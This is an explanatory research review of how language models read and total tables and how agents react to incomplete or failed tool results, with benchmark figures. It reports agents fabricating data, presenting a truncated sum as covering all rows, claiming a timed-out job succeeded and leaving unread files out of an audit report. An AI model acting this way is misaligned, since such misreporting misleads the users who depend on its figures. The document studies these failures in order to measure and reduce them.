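In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues repeated a short block of two symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long and then flipped some of the symbols at random. The three models they tested copied the string less accurately when fewer symbols were flipped and more of the repetition remained, which supports their explanation. They also changed the network by giving each token a row and a column number, so that a copy on a new line sits directly below its source. With this change and some extra training on copying,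 a model with only 1.4 billion parameters did much better than the commercial models on these tasks, which also supports their explanation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports a similar gain from a built-in copying component, which reproduced random sequences almost perfectly at distances where ordinary models of the same size got worse.

The shop's file has about 400 characters, a different month at the start of each row and no repeated values. On this evidence, a strong 2026 model would probably retype it correctly most of the time, although Guo and colleagues tested random letters, not digits. Both tests also used a single list in a fresh prompt, whereas late in a session the context may contain an original table, a corrected one and a version in euros, all with a row that begins "Jun,502,". A model that finds its place by matching the nearby text could then continue from the wrong version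 and accurately copy outdated figures.

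## Reading and calculating over a table in the context

A model that totals a column without running code has to do more than copy numbers. For the shop's annual revenue, it has to find each month's row, pick the revenue out of the four numbers there, keep track of which months it has already counted, and add. The model receives the table as one sequence of tokens, without values lined up under their headings, so it has to work out from the commas and line breaks that 18734.50, the second number in its row, belongs to the "Revenue" column.

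A model could easily misread the June row. Its revenue, $23,081.60, needs quotation marks in a CSV file because otherwise the comma counts as a column separator. A model that overlooks the quotation marks reads a revenue of $23 and refunds of 081.60, and shifts every later value in the row one column to the right. The annual total then comes to 241,793.55, which looks plausible but is almost 9 per cent below the correct total of 264,852.15.

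A model that loses track of the rows can make an even less visible error. If it skips June and counts July twice, its total is 264,235.70, only about 0.2 per cent too low. It has still added twelve numbers, so counting them would not expose the mistake.

Sums by group, such as revenue per quarter, require a running total for each group. If the model counts June in the third quarter, the second quarter falls from 64,099.65 to 41,018.05 and the third rises from 64,514.30 to 87,595.90, but the four quarters still add up to the correct annual total. Wes McKinney, who created pandas, tested models on grouped sums over small CSV files for a December 2025 blog post, *Can LLMs give us AGI if they are bad at arithmetic?*

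### Errors in the addition

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) tested addition with no table to read. They asked models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. As the numbers got longer, accuracy dropped well below 100 per cent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Most models were already making some errors at 20 digits.

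Misalignment is one of two kinds of mistake that together account for 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted it by three places, the length of a three-digit token, and Bie and colleagues suspect that tokenization causes many of these errors.

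The other is what they call a close carry error, in which the model fails to carry the one when a column of digits adds up to 10, or carries when the column adds up to only 9. The first step in the shop's sum, 18734.50 plus 17205.90, could produce either mistake. The units add up to 10, counting the one carried from the decimals, and a missed carry gives 35930.40 instead of 35940.40. The hundreds add up to 9, and an unnecessary carry gives 36940.40. If the rest of the sum is correct, the annual total ends up 10 too low or 1,000 too high.

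The simple formula that treats errors as independent failed for copying, but it works fairly well here when each close carry counts as a separate chance of error. The shop's values have at most seven digits, far fewer than the numbers on which the models did worst, although Bie and colleagues note occasional failures even with two or three digits.

Gemini 2.5 Pro still made a few errors when it could execute code. In those cases it either ran no code or miscopied the result into its answer.

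### Adding by hand when Python is available

In many of the agent runs Roig analyzed, the model had a Python tool but did the sums itself. Three of the tasks asked for figures from CSV files, and Roig read 30 runs of each task for each of three models. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 80 of its 90 runs, Llama 4 Maverick in 45, and the much smaller Granite 4 Small in 3.

The easiest of these tasks was to count the customers in a file of about 75 lines and find their average age. Granite read the file into its context and estimated both figures in all 30 runs, and it got every run wrong. In another task, to total the value of a region's orders, it once estimated 305,460 when the correct figure was 920,968.

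In other runs, the models made up data, although they could have retrieved the real data with one tool call. Granite sometimes created a database, filled it with a few rows of fake data and answered from those. In one run, it tried to run a program that added 123.45 and 67.89, which look like placeholders, but the program failed because of a formatting error. Granite then confirmed that Python was working by printing "Hello World", but instead of trying the program again, it saved 191.34, the sum of the two numbers, as the region's total. After failing to debug its code for the customer task, Llama wrote "Let's say 'total_customers' is 100 and 'average_age' is 35.5" and saved those numbers as its answer.

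Adding by hand can also work. In one run, Llama picked out the twelve orders from the right region, all with five-digit values, and wrote down a running total after each one until it reached the correct sum, 567,918. The shop's table also has twelve revenue figures. Writing down each total means the model only has to add two numbers at a time, and it leaves a record of which rows have been counted. But this was the only one of Llama's 21 successful runs on that task to use this method. All three models date from 2025 and ran without a reasoning mode, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents.

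### How table size and faulty data affect accuracy

In June 2025, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, published a test that varies the size of a table while keeping the question the same. Twelve data science experts supplied clean tables and questions, each with a single answer that a program can calculate. Other programs then introduced one of five kinds of fault into at most 10 per cent of the rows:

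- missing values
- placeholders and obvious mistakes, such as 9999
- implausible extremes, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- mixed formats, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds"
- contradictions between cells, such as a trip that ends before it starts

To answer correctly, the model has to correct a faulty value if the rest of the table determines the correct value, and otherwise leave out the row. The prompt contained the whole table and a warning about all five kinds of fault. The models answered either directly or with a Python tool. The table below gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of the nine model configurations, on ten-column tables of about 8,000 tokens.

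| Model | Clean, no code | Clean, code | Missing values, no code | Missing values, code | Contradictions, no code | Contradictions, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.0 | 98.1 | 13.2 | 37.7 | 12.5 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 84.9 | 50.9 | 73.6 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini | 83.0 | 100 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 32.1 | 41.1 |

On clean tables, GPT-4.1 scored 17 per cent without code and 98 per cent with it. It had evidently understood the questions, and nearly all of its mistakes without code came from misreading the table or miscalculating. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), a study for the research firm Mathematica, also found large errors on complex survey data when models relied on reasoning alone.

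Code helped much less with faulty data, because a script that averages a column will include a 9999 unless the model writes it to exclude that value. Gu and colleagues mention a drop of 59 per cent for o4-mini with code, but that figure matches only the results for tables with contradictions. With mixed formats, the problem in the shop's June cell, o4-mini still got 79 per cent right.

Gu and colleagues also ran four of the configurations on tables of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Without code, accuracy fell to almost zero at 16,000 tokens, while with code it stayed roughly level. When two tables had the same number of tokens, the models did better on the one with more columns and fewer rows. Their written reasoning suggests this is because they tended to go through the table row by row, so each extra row added a step and another chance of error. If so, a long table is hard mainly because it has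 many rows, and less because the text is long.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, repeated the 8,000-token test with five other models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, with 49.8 per cent of answers correct without code and 59.7 per cent with it. GPT-5 Mini got 27.2 and 56.9 per cent. o4-mini scored higher than both, averaging about 59 and 68 per cent across the clean tables and the five kinds of fault. None of the five is a leading model, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

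The same team separated the effect of faulty data from that of calculation. In 154 of the faulty tables, reviewers repaired every error that affected the answer. Three models then answered the questions using the original tables, copies with the errors marked, and the repaired tables. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original, no code | Original, code | Errors marked, code | Repaired, no code | Repaired, code |
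|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 16.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 29.2 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35.7 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 37.0 | 97.4 |

Using code on repaired tables, all three models were right at least 92 per cent of the time, so most of their errors with code on unrepaired tables came from handling the faults. Marking the faults helped much less than repairing them, because the model still had to decide what to do about each one. Without code, GPT-5 Mini was right only 37 per cent of the time even on repaired tables, and those errors must have come from reading and calculating.

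Unlike the other models, MiniMax-M2.5 did worse with code on the original tables. In a related experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 207 of its 900 submissions with code were invalid, compared with 8 without code, so it may have had trouble with the required format.

That experiment also tested whether row order matters. The models had to list the faulty rows relevant to a question, and the researchers changed only where those rows appeared in the table. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all of them 43.9 per cent of the time when they were near the top and 60.6 per cent of the time when they were near the bottom. The effect was smaller with code. Sorting a table can therefore affect which errors a model notices, even though it should not change the table's total.

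### Shifted cells and table formats

Tables taken from scanned documents or web pages often have cells in the wrong place. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues at Microsoft wrote programs that distorted Wikipedia tables in ways a careful person could undo (*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, 2026). They kept 506 questions whose answers the distortions did not change, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on them in May 2026. Without code, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.4 per cent on intact tables to 60.9 per cent on distorted ones, and Opus's fell from 88.0 to 72.5 per cent. With code, GPT-5.4 reached 65.0 per cent on the distorted tables and Opus reached 78.9 per cent.

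On intact tables, code made almost no difference to either model, though it had a large effect in *RADAR*. This is probably because many questions about Wikipedia tables only require finding one cell or comparing a few cells.

Accuracy depended heavily on the direction of the shift. When some rows had moved sideways, Opus answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly without code, and GPT-5.4 answered 86 per cent. When some columns had slid up or down relative to the others, they answered only 38 and 26 per cent correctly. A strong model would therefore probably notice if June's row spilled into an extra column. But if the shop's refunds all slid down by one row, almost every month would still have a believable refund figure, taken from the month before. Net revenue would be wrong in every month, even though the total for the year would be right.

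Adding a warning about distortions to the prompt raised overall accuracy but helped little with vertical shifts. When the models had the table as text and could use code, Opus improved from 52 to 57 per cent on vertical shifts, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 36 per cent. Dutta and colleagues found that the models tend to assume a table is well formed and often discard inconsistent entries instead of putting them back where they belong.

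The choice of text format seems to matter much less. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) compared formats including HTML, with 2,000 questions per condition, and found differences within the margin of uncertainty for most models. Using images instead of text can reduce accuracy more. Without code, GPT-5.4 got 70.4 per cent right on images of intact tables, 11 points lower than with text, although Opus lost only 2 points.

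Table size also mattered more than format in *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), which presents the same data as structured and semi-structured tables. On long tables, GPT-4o got 28.9 per cent right with the structured version and 27.1 per cent with the semi-structured one. All the systems had trouble with tables of more than 20 columns. Gu and colleagues found an advantage for wide tables, but they compared tables with the same number of tokens, so the wider ones had fewer rows.

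### Exact totals over long inputs

Many tests of long inputs ask the model to find one fact in a mass of irrelevant text. A model can do well on them and still be unable to produce a total, which depends on every item. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests the ability to produce such totals. In its synthetic part, the model receives a long list of short texts with dates and user IDs, and must answer questions such as how many texts belong to a certain category. The researchers removed texts that were hard to classify, so the difficulty lies in going through the whole list and keeping count.

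Most models scored below 50 per cent with an input of 128,000 tokens. These scores may overstate their accuracy, because a wrong number earns partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error. A model that was off by one on every counting question would score 75 per cent on those questions, and one that was off by five would score 24 per cent, even though all of those answers would be wrong in a financial report.

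More reasoning did not reliably help. A higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5 nano's results on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 tried to classify every text in writing and often ran out of room. Of the reasoning traces that Bertsch and colleagues checked, 56 per cent contained no answer. Writing out each step, which worked for Llama on twelve orders, becomes impractical with thousands of items.

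In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (March 2026), Gemini 3 Pro got the highest score on the synthetic part, 78.4 per cent, while DeepSeek V3.1 got 51.9 per cent. Both models are older than those leading in December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was also far ahead of the others on shorter inputs in Bertsch and colleagues' own tests, but its lead over Claude Sonnet had disappeared by 256,000 tokens.

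A low score on a long input could come from the length or from the difficulty of the task. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports results that help separate the two. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3-235B scored 92.3 per cent on questions about a single document but 75.5 per cent on questions that required counting or calculating across several. The length was the same, so the 17-point gap comes from the task. The effect of length shows in the results of another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, whose score on the second type of question fell from 92.6 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 80.8 at 128,000 and 59.6 at 200,000.

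That still doesn't show whether the extra text or the extra items caused the decline, since a longer collection usually has more to count. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) has the same ambiguity. It found that three older models, including GPT-4o mini, became steadily less accurate as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, though all the tables fit comfortably in the context window.

Tests with much shorter records suggest that the number of items itself affects accuracy. *OpenQlaw* (2026) describes an agent that analyzes images of two-dimensional quantum materials and records what it observes. In the paper's tests, the model correctly counted the records in its context in 40 per cent of trials when they were raw text and 42 per cent when they were structured. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 15 records, slightly more than the number of months in the shop example. A version that takes the count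 from stored data was correct in all 684 trials.

Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as the load grows. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) gave a model questions that required counting events, with all the events visible in its context. Its accuracy was 95.8, 76.7, 90.7 and 72.9 per cent, from the lightest load to the heaviest. On records of software work, most of its failures occurred because steps were missing from its context. When every step was visible, it still miscounted, usually by counting too many.

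As the OpenQlaw records got longer, the model also gave estimates more often instead of exact counts. In one trial, the image analysis returned 97 candidate observations, but the model reported 100.

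## Incomplete or failed tool results

An agent that reads and adds without error can still report a wrong total if a tool gave it only part of the data, as with the earlier sales file that was cut off after nine months. When a tool denies access, it returns an error message with no figures, so the agent could report a total only by inventing one. But if the tool stops partway without a message, the agent can get a total by adding up the genuine rows it received.

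In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon University describe an agent that received only half the rows of a table because the read was truncated. It answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was $48,750. The agent had correctly added the rows it received, but it had no grounds for writing "across all rows".

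### An experiment with 2,100 faulty runs

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic, which deliberately makes tools fail. The agents had eight tools for working with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The 30 tasks varied in the minimum number of tool calls they needed, from two to seven. Each task had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed.

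The environment produced nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and retrying worked half the time. The other six persisted no matter how often the agent retried. Four of these gave a visible error, such as "permission denied". The remaining two looked like successful calls. One returned corrupted output, and the other, called "partial success", returned a reduced but plausible result. For some web requests, partial success seems to have rescaled the numbers instead of removing rows, so "partial data" here includes some altered values.

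The agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each combination of task and compatible fault three times, for 2,100 runs with faults. Another model compared the final answers with the correct ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

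| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek and Haiku were correct about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A user who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

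The results also varied widely by type of fault:

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
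| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication for every agent. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2 per cent of runs with partial data. Permission errors mostly led to honest failures, in part because the environment stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. Without that restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on the same tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, while the smaller Llama's rose only from zero to 4.2 per cent.

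The figure of 38.3 per cent probably understates the effect of partial data. The fault was triggered in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it left the data unchanged, for instance because the result had only one row. If all the fabricated answers came from the 223 runs with changed data, the rate in those runs would be about 56 per cent. But some of the wrong answers might have occurred without the fault. The researchers ran each agent 90 times with working tools but do not report how often it was wrong in those runs.

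Kaynar and colleagues conclude that fault type affects fabrication more than the choice of model does. In their analysis, fault type explains about 6 per cent of the variation between runs and the model explains about 4 per cent, so most of the variation must come from other things, such as the task or chance.

### Changing only the returned content

The nine faults affected different tools and responded differently to retries, so comparing them can't show that the returned content caused the fabrication. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the tool, the faulty call and its behaviour on retry the same and changed only what the call returned. They used 27 tasks, again with four agents and three repetitions.

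| Returned content | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial result | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

This is good evidence that the content matters. The share of honest failures hardly changed, so a plain denial mainly replaced wrong answers with correct ones. This is probably because an agent looks for another source when it knows one is unavailable, but has no reason to when it already has plausible rows.

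The effect was strongest for DeepSeek, which fabricated answers in 25 per cent of runs with partial data and in none where a tool returned a message that the data was unavailable. The rates for the smaller Llama were 37 and 33 per cent, so it often gave a wrong answer even after that message.

The researchers attribute the errors with partial data to silent ingestion, the unquestioning use of damaged results. To test this, they had the agents choose each action without first writing out their reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall, and from 38 to 52 per cent with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Writing out their reasoning apparently gave the agents a chance to notice that a result looked incomplete and avoid making up an answer, but did not help them find the missing data.

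The main difficulty seems to be that agents don't notice when a tool result is incomplete. Telling the agent never to fabricate answers made it invent fewer after visible errors, but not when it received partial data and was unaware of any problem.

### Fabrication after repeated attempts

In the runs with persistent faults, agents that retried less fabricated more often. Those that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7 per cent of 1,322 runs, and those that retried it three or more times did so in 7.0 per cent of 129 runs. About 94 per cent of the fabricating runs had no more than one retry, so few of them came after repeated failures had used up most of the agent's steps.

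That last figure is less striking than it looks, because 86 per cent of these runs had no more than one retry. The comparison also mixes different faults. A partial result looks like a success, so the agent sees no failure to retry, and these runs, which had the most fabrication, all fall in the low-retry group. When a tool denied access outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however many times the agent retried. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that repeated failure drives agents to fabricate, but it also doesn't show that retrying makes them more honest.

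For partial or malformed data, the researchers counted how often agents repeated the affected call, whether or not it had visibly failed. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. They repeated it more often in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating helps. Repeating the identical call could not have recovered the missing rows, because the environment damaged the result each time. A different call, such as a query for the table's row count, might have shown that rows were missing.

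### Similar results from AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), published in July, describes a related test that records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed. The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. Fixed rules decide whether the agent passes. Forty scenarios involve visible problems (timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields). In another forty, the tool reports no error but returns outdated values, contradictions, answers to a different question, or nothing at all. The remaining forty concern security.

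| Agent | Passed with a visible problem (of 40) | Passed with faulty data and no error (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple harness | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before each action | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

In one scenario, a user asks for the current population of India, but the tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labeled with its year. Llama and both versions of Gemini presented this figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that the figure was old and added a United Nations estimate of 1.43 billion for 2024. GPT-4.1 mini also gave the newer figure.

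These results support the claim by Kaynar and colleagues that faults without an error message are more dangerous than faults with one. AgentCheck doesn't test truncated data. The closest fault it tests is an empty result with no error, which agents handled correctly in only 21 of 50 cases. In RetryRealistic, however, an empty result caused only slightly more fabrication than a denial. The difference may arise because AgentCheck fails an agent that takes an empty result to mean that no such records exist, and because the tasks in RetryRealistic offered another way to find the answer.

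Weaker models can also go wrong after an obvious tool failure. Llama passed only three of the ten timeout scenarios. In one scenario, a tool for checking a schedule timed out, but Llama reported that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job.

Mazumder and Lia wrote all the faulty-data scenarios themselves but adapted most of the scenarios with visible problems from an existing benchmark. The two sets may therefore differ in difficulty, and Mazumder and Lia advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. Both studies used mostly small or mid-tier models, and neither included a leading model of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest current agents.

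### Truncated results in working systems

Both teams created the faults themselves, so their figures measure how agents react to damaged results, not how often agents receive them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a deployed harness that truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, over 720 runs. The harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each truncated result, which broke the structure of the data every time. One field reached the model in only 4.7 per cent of 742 calls, while another field from the same results reached it in 99.3 per cent, probably because the second field came earlier in the text. One result had 128 records and 33,370 characters, so the model would have received less than a fifth of it.

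The paper proposes shortening the data by dropping whole rows, which preserved every field in a simulation, so the remaining records would be usable. But a tidy result with fewer rows closely resembles the partial data that misled agents in RetryRealistic, so the harness would need to report how many rows it had left out.

Some tools report incomplete results as complete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a production system whose keyword search returned at most ten documents. The code that turned the result into text for the model did not have the total number of matches, so it wrote "Found 10 document(s)" whether the database contained ten matches or a thousand. Another tool searched only the first million characters of each field, but if it found nothing, it reported "Searched the FULL text". An agent could read such a message carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion.

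The agent can also create the gap itself by reading only part of the data. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which GPT-5.6 Terra, a more recent model than most of those above, opened 75 of 100 program files. In its report, the model listed the areas it had covered but did not mention the 25 unread files. In another task, it opened 136 of 221 files. These are individual transcripts about program code, but an agent could also print the first 50 lines of a table and treat them as the whole table.

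### Is the $32,000 total a fabrication?

Kaynar and colleagues count the $32,000 answer as a fabrication because it is wrong and the agent stated it as fact. But they acknowledge that a total calculated from truncated rows is grounded in the rows the agent received. If a fabricated value is one that the available data does not support, the sum is not fabricated, but the claim that it covers every row is unsupported.

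The distinction matters for finding a remedy, though it makes little difference to someone relying on the total. A program that checks whether the agent's figures follow from its tool results would accept $32,000, because that figure does follow from them, but a row count would catch the error.

It also matters whether the agent could have detected the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same wrong answer even though the agents had different information. In one run, a later tool call may return data that contradicts the error before the agent answers, while in the other such data may arrive too late or never. An agent asked for a year's revenue can see that some months are missing, but half of a list of orders may look complete.

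"Undetected missing data" is therefore a better description of the $32,000 case, at least if nothing in the tool results revealed the gap. If the agent had seen the true row count and still written "across all rows", its claim would be closer to a fabrication. The published rates don't distinguish these two cases from each other or from figures with no source at all. So the 38.3 per cent for partial data is a rate of confident wrong answers, and the rate of outright invention must be lower.

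### Answering when the input is missing

Agents sometimes give a figure even after noticing that data is missing. *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis with faulty inputs, describes a task that asked for the entries common to two personnel lists, after the researchers had removed one of the files. Qwen3.6-27B noted in its reasoning that the question mentioned two files but only one was there. It then wrote a script that printed an overlap of 0 if the second file was missing, and gave "0" as its answer. The correct response was that the overlap couldn't be calculated without the second file.

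This zero is a fabrication, even though the program that produced it ran without error. It is more misleading than a blank because a reader would take it to mean that the lists have no one in common.

OpenAI measured similar behaviour in chatbots by asking them questions about charts with the charts removed. Its GPT-5 system card, a safety report published in August 2025, shows that the older model o3 gave a deceptive answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning version. When questions required a web browser and the browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61 per cent for o3 and 11 per cent for gpt-5-thinking.

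OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for such situations by giving it partly or entirely impossible tasks, with disabled tools, error codes or missing inputs, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. The large drop suggests that the training worked, although the two models differ in other ways. On a broader set of unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking recognized only 53 per cent of those it should have declined, compared with 44 per cent for o3.

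The improvement did not fully carry over to later models. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI repeated the test with missing charts and separated prompts with strict rules for the answer's format from more lenient ones.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

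Some of the strict prompts told the model to output only an integer. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized this instruction over admitting that the chart was missing. That can only be part of the explanation, because the rate also rose with lenient prompts. The result still matters for agents that fill in spreadsheets or databases, where a numeric field may leave no room to explain that a file did not arrive.

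Such failures are much rarer in ordinary use, where most inputs are present. Automated monitors classified 1.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's responses to real users as deceptive, down from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. This category includes invented citations and overconfidence as well as false statements about tool results.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

OpenAI's researchers argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because the usual ways of training and scoring them reward it. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, summarizes the argument with OpenAI's comparison to a multiple-choice exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so a student can't lose by guessing. If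 a wrong answer lost the student one point, the expected score would be p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and guessing would beat leaving a blank only when p was above one half.

The GPT-5 system card gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On this test, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, so it declined only about 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. Ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

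SimpleQA tests what a model remembers rather than how it handles a missing file, but the incentive is similar. A test that counts only correct totals gives no points to a model that reports an unreadable table, and none to a model that invents a total. The results for gpt-5-thinking fit this explanation, because the behaviour changed when OpenAI changed the reward. They are not a controlled test, which would require training the same model with and without the new rewards.

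The argument applies best when the model has some sign that data is missing, as Qwen3.6 did. It applies less to the $32,000 total, because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole has no sign that it is guessing. OpenAI's training examples with disabled tools and error codes also involved visible failures. The reported tests used missing charts and browser errors, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would detect that a table had lost half its rows.

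There is some evidence of progress in newer models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a measure of input hallucination, which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Anthropic tested each model in about 4,100 sessions, mostly in simulated situations, and another Claude model scored the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the scenarios chosen. The measure also does not separate out tool results that arrive incomplete without an error.

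## Reporting values from tool results

An agent can also report a wrong number after its tools have returned complete and correct data. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a simulated airline booking in which a tool returned the customer's original fare as $161, but the agent told the customer it was $131. The agent then quoted $69 for an upgrade and the customer agreed, but the system charged $209. The test still scored the run as a success. The paper suggests that the agent lowered the original fare to make the upgrade look cheaper. But a lower original fare makes the fare difference larger, so the agent may have just got a digit wrong.

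*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about correct results from real web services, such as hotel searches and company filings. The best score was about 77 per cent. On questions that required filtering or calculation, every model did better by writing code than by answering directly. On questions that only required finding one value in the data, 10 of the 15 did better by answering directly. The main scoring method penalized extra words around a correct answer, but all the models scored well below 90 per cent even under the most lenient method. These models are now old, and a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model picked the wrong entry or miscopied the right one.

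### Computed, seen and used

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, divide the path to an answer into three stages. They ask whether the agent's tool computed the right value, whether that value reached the agent's context, and whether the agent answered with it. For the shop, the questions would be whether a script calculated 264,852.15, whether the agent saw that number, and whether the agent gave it to the owner.

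The tool in their study is PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and always produces the same result from the same input file. The agents had to write an input file, run the simulation and answer a multiple-choice question, such as what the pH would be after adding acid. The wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit, so a rough estimate was not enough. The researchers started with 200 existing questions, reran them all and dropped 42 that had missing units, wrong answers or other defects. Of the 158 that remained, 137 had numerical answers.

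The main comparison was between two ways of delivering the simulator's report. In one, the harness pasted the report into the context, up to 100,000 characters. In the other, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent the section headings with line numbers, so the agent could open the part it needed. Many harnesses save long outputs to files to keep the context short.

Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and searched for the right value in both the output and every tool result the agents had received. This located each failure without a person or another model having to judge it. A search can match the same number on an unrelated line, but the searches agreed with a manual reading in 52 of 58 cases.

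Let p be the share of runs that computed the right value, s the share of those runs in which the agent also saw the value, and c the share of those in which it then answered correctly. The product p × s × c is the share of all runs that passed all three stages. Overall accuracy is somewhat higher, because agents sometimes choose the right option without seeing the value. The table gives p, s and c for numerical questions, as percentages.

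| Model | Report | Computed (p) | Seen, if computed (s) | Correct, if seen (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Saved | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Pasted | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Saved | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Saved | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Saved | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |

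For GPT-5.2, the product is 59.8 per cent with the pasted report and 46.7 per cent with the saved one. Starting from the pasted rates, switching only p to its lower saved-report value would lower the product by 2.3 points. Switching only s would lower it by 3.7 points, and switching only c by 8.1 points. So most of the loss occurred after the right value was already in GPT-5.2's context. Zhang and colleagues use a more careful version of this calculation, which includes the unsupported answers, and attribute 7.7 points of an 11.4-point loss to the final stage and 2.5 points to values that the agent never saw.

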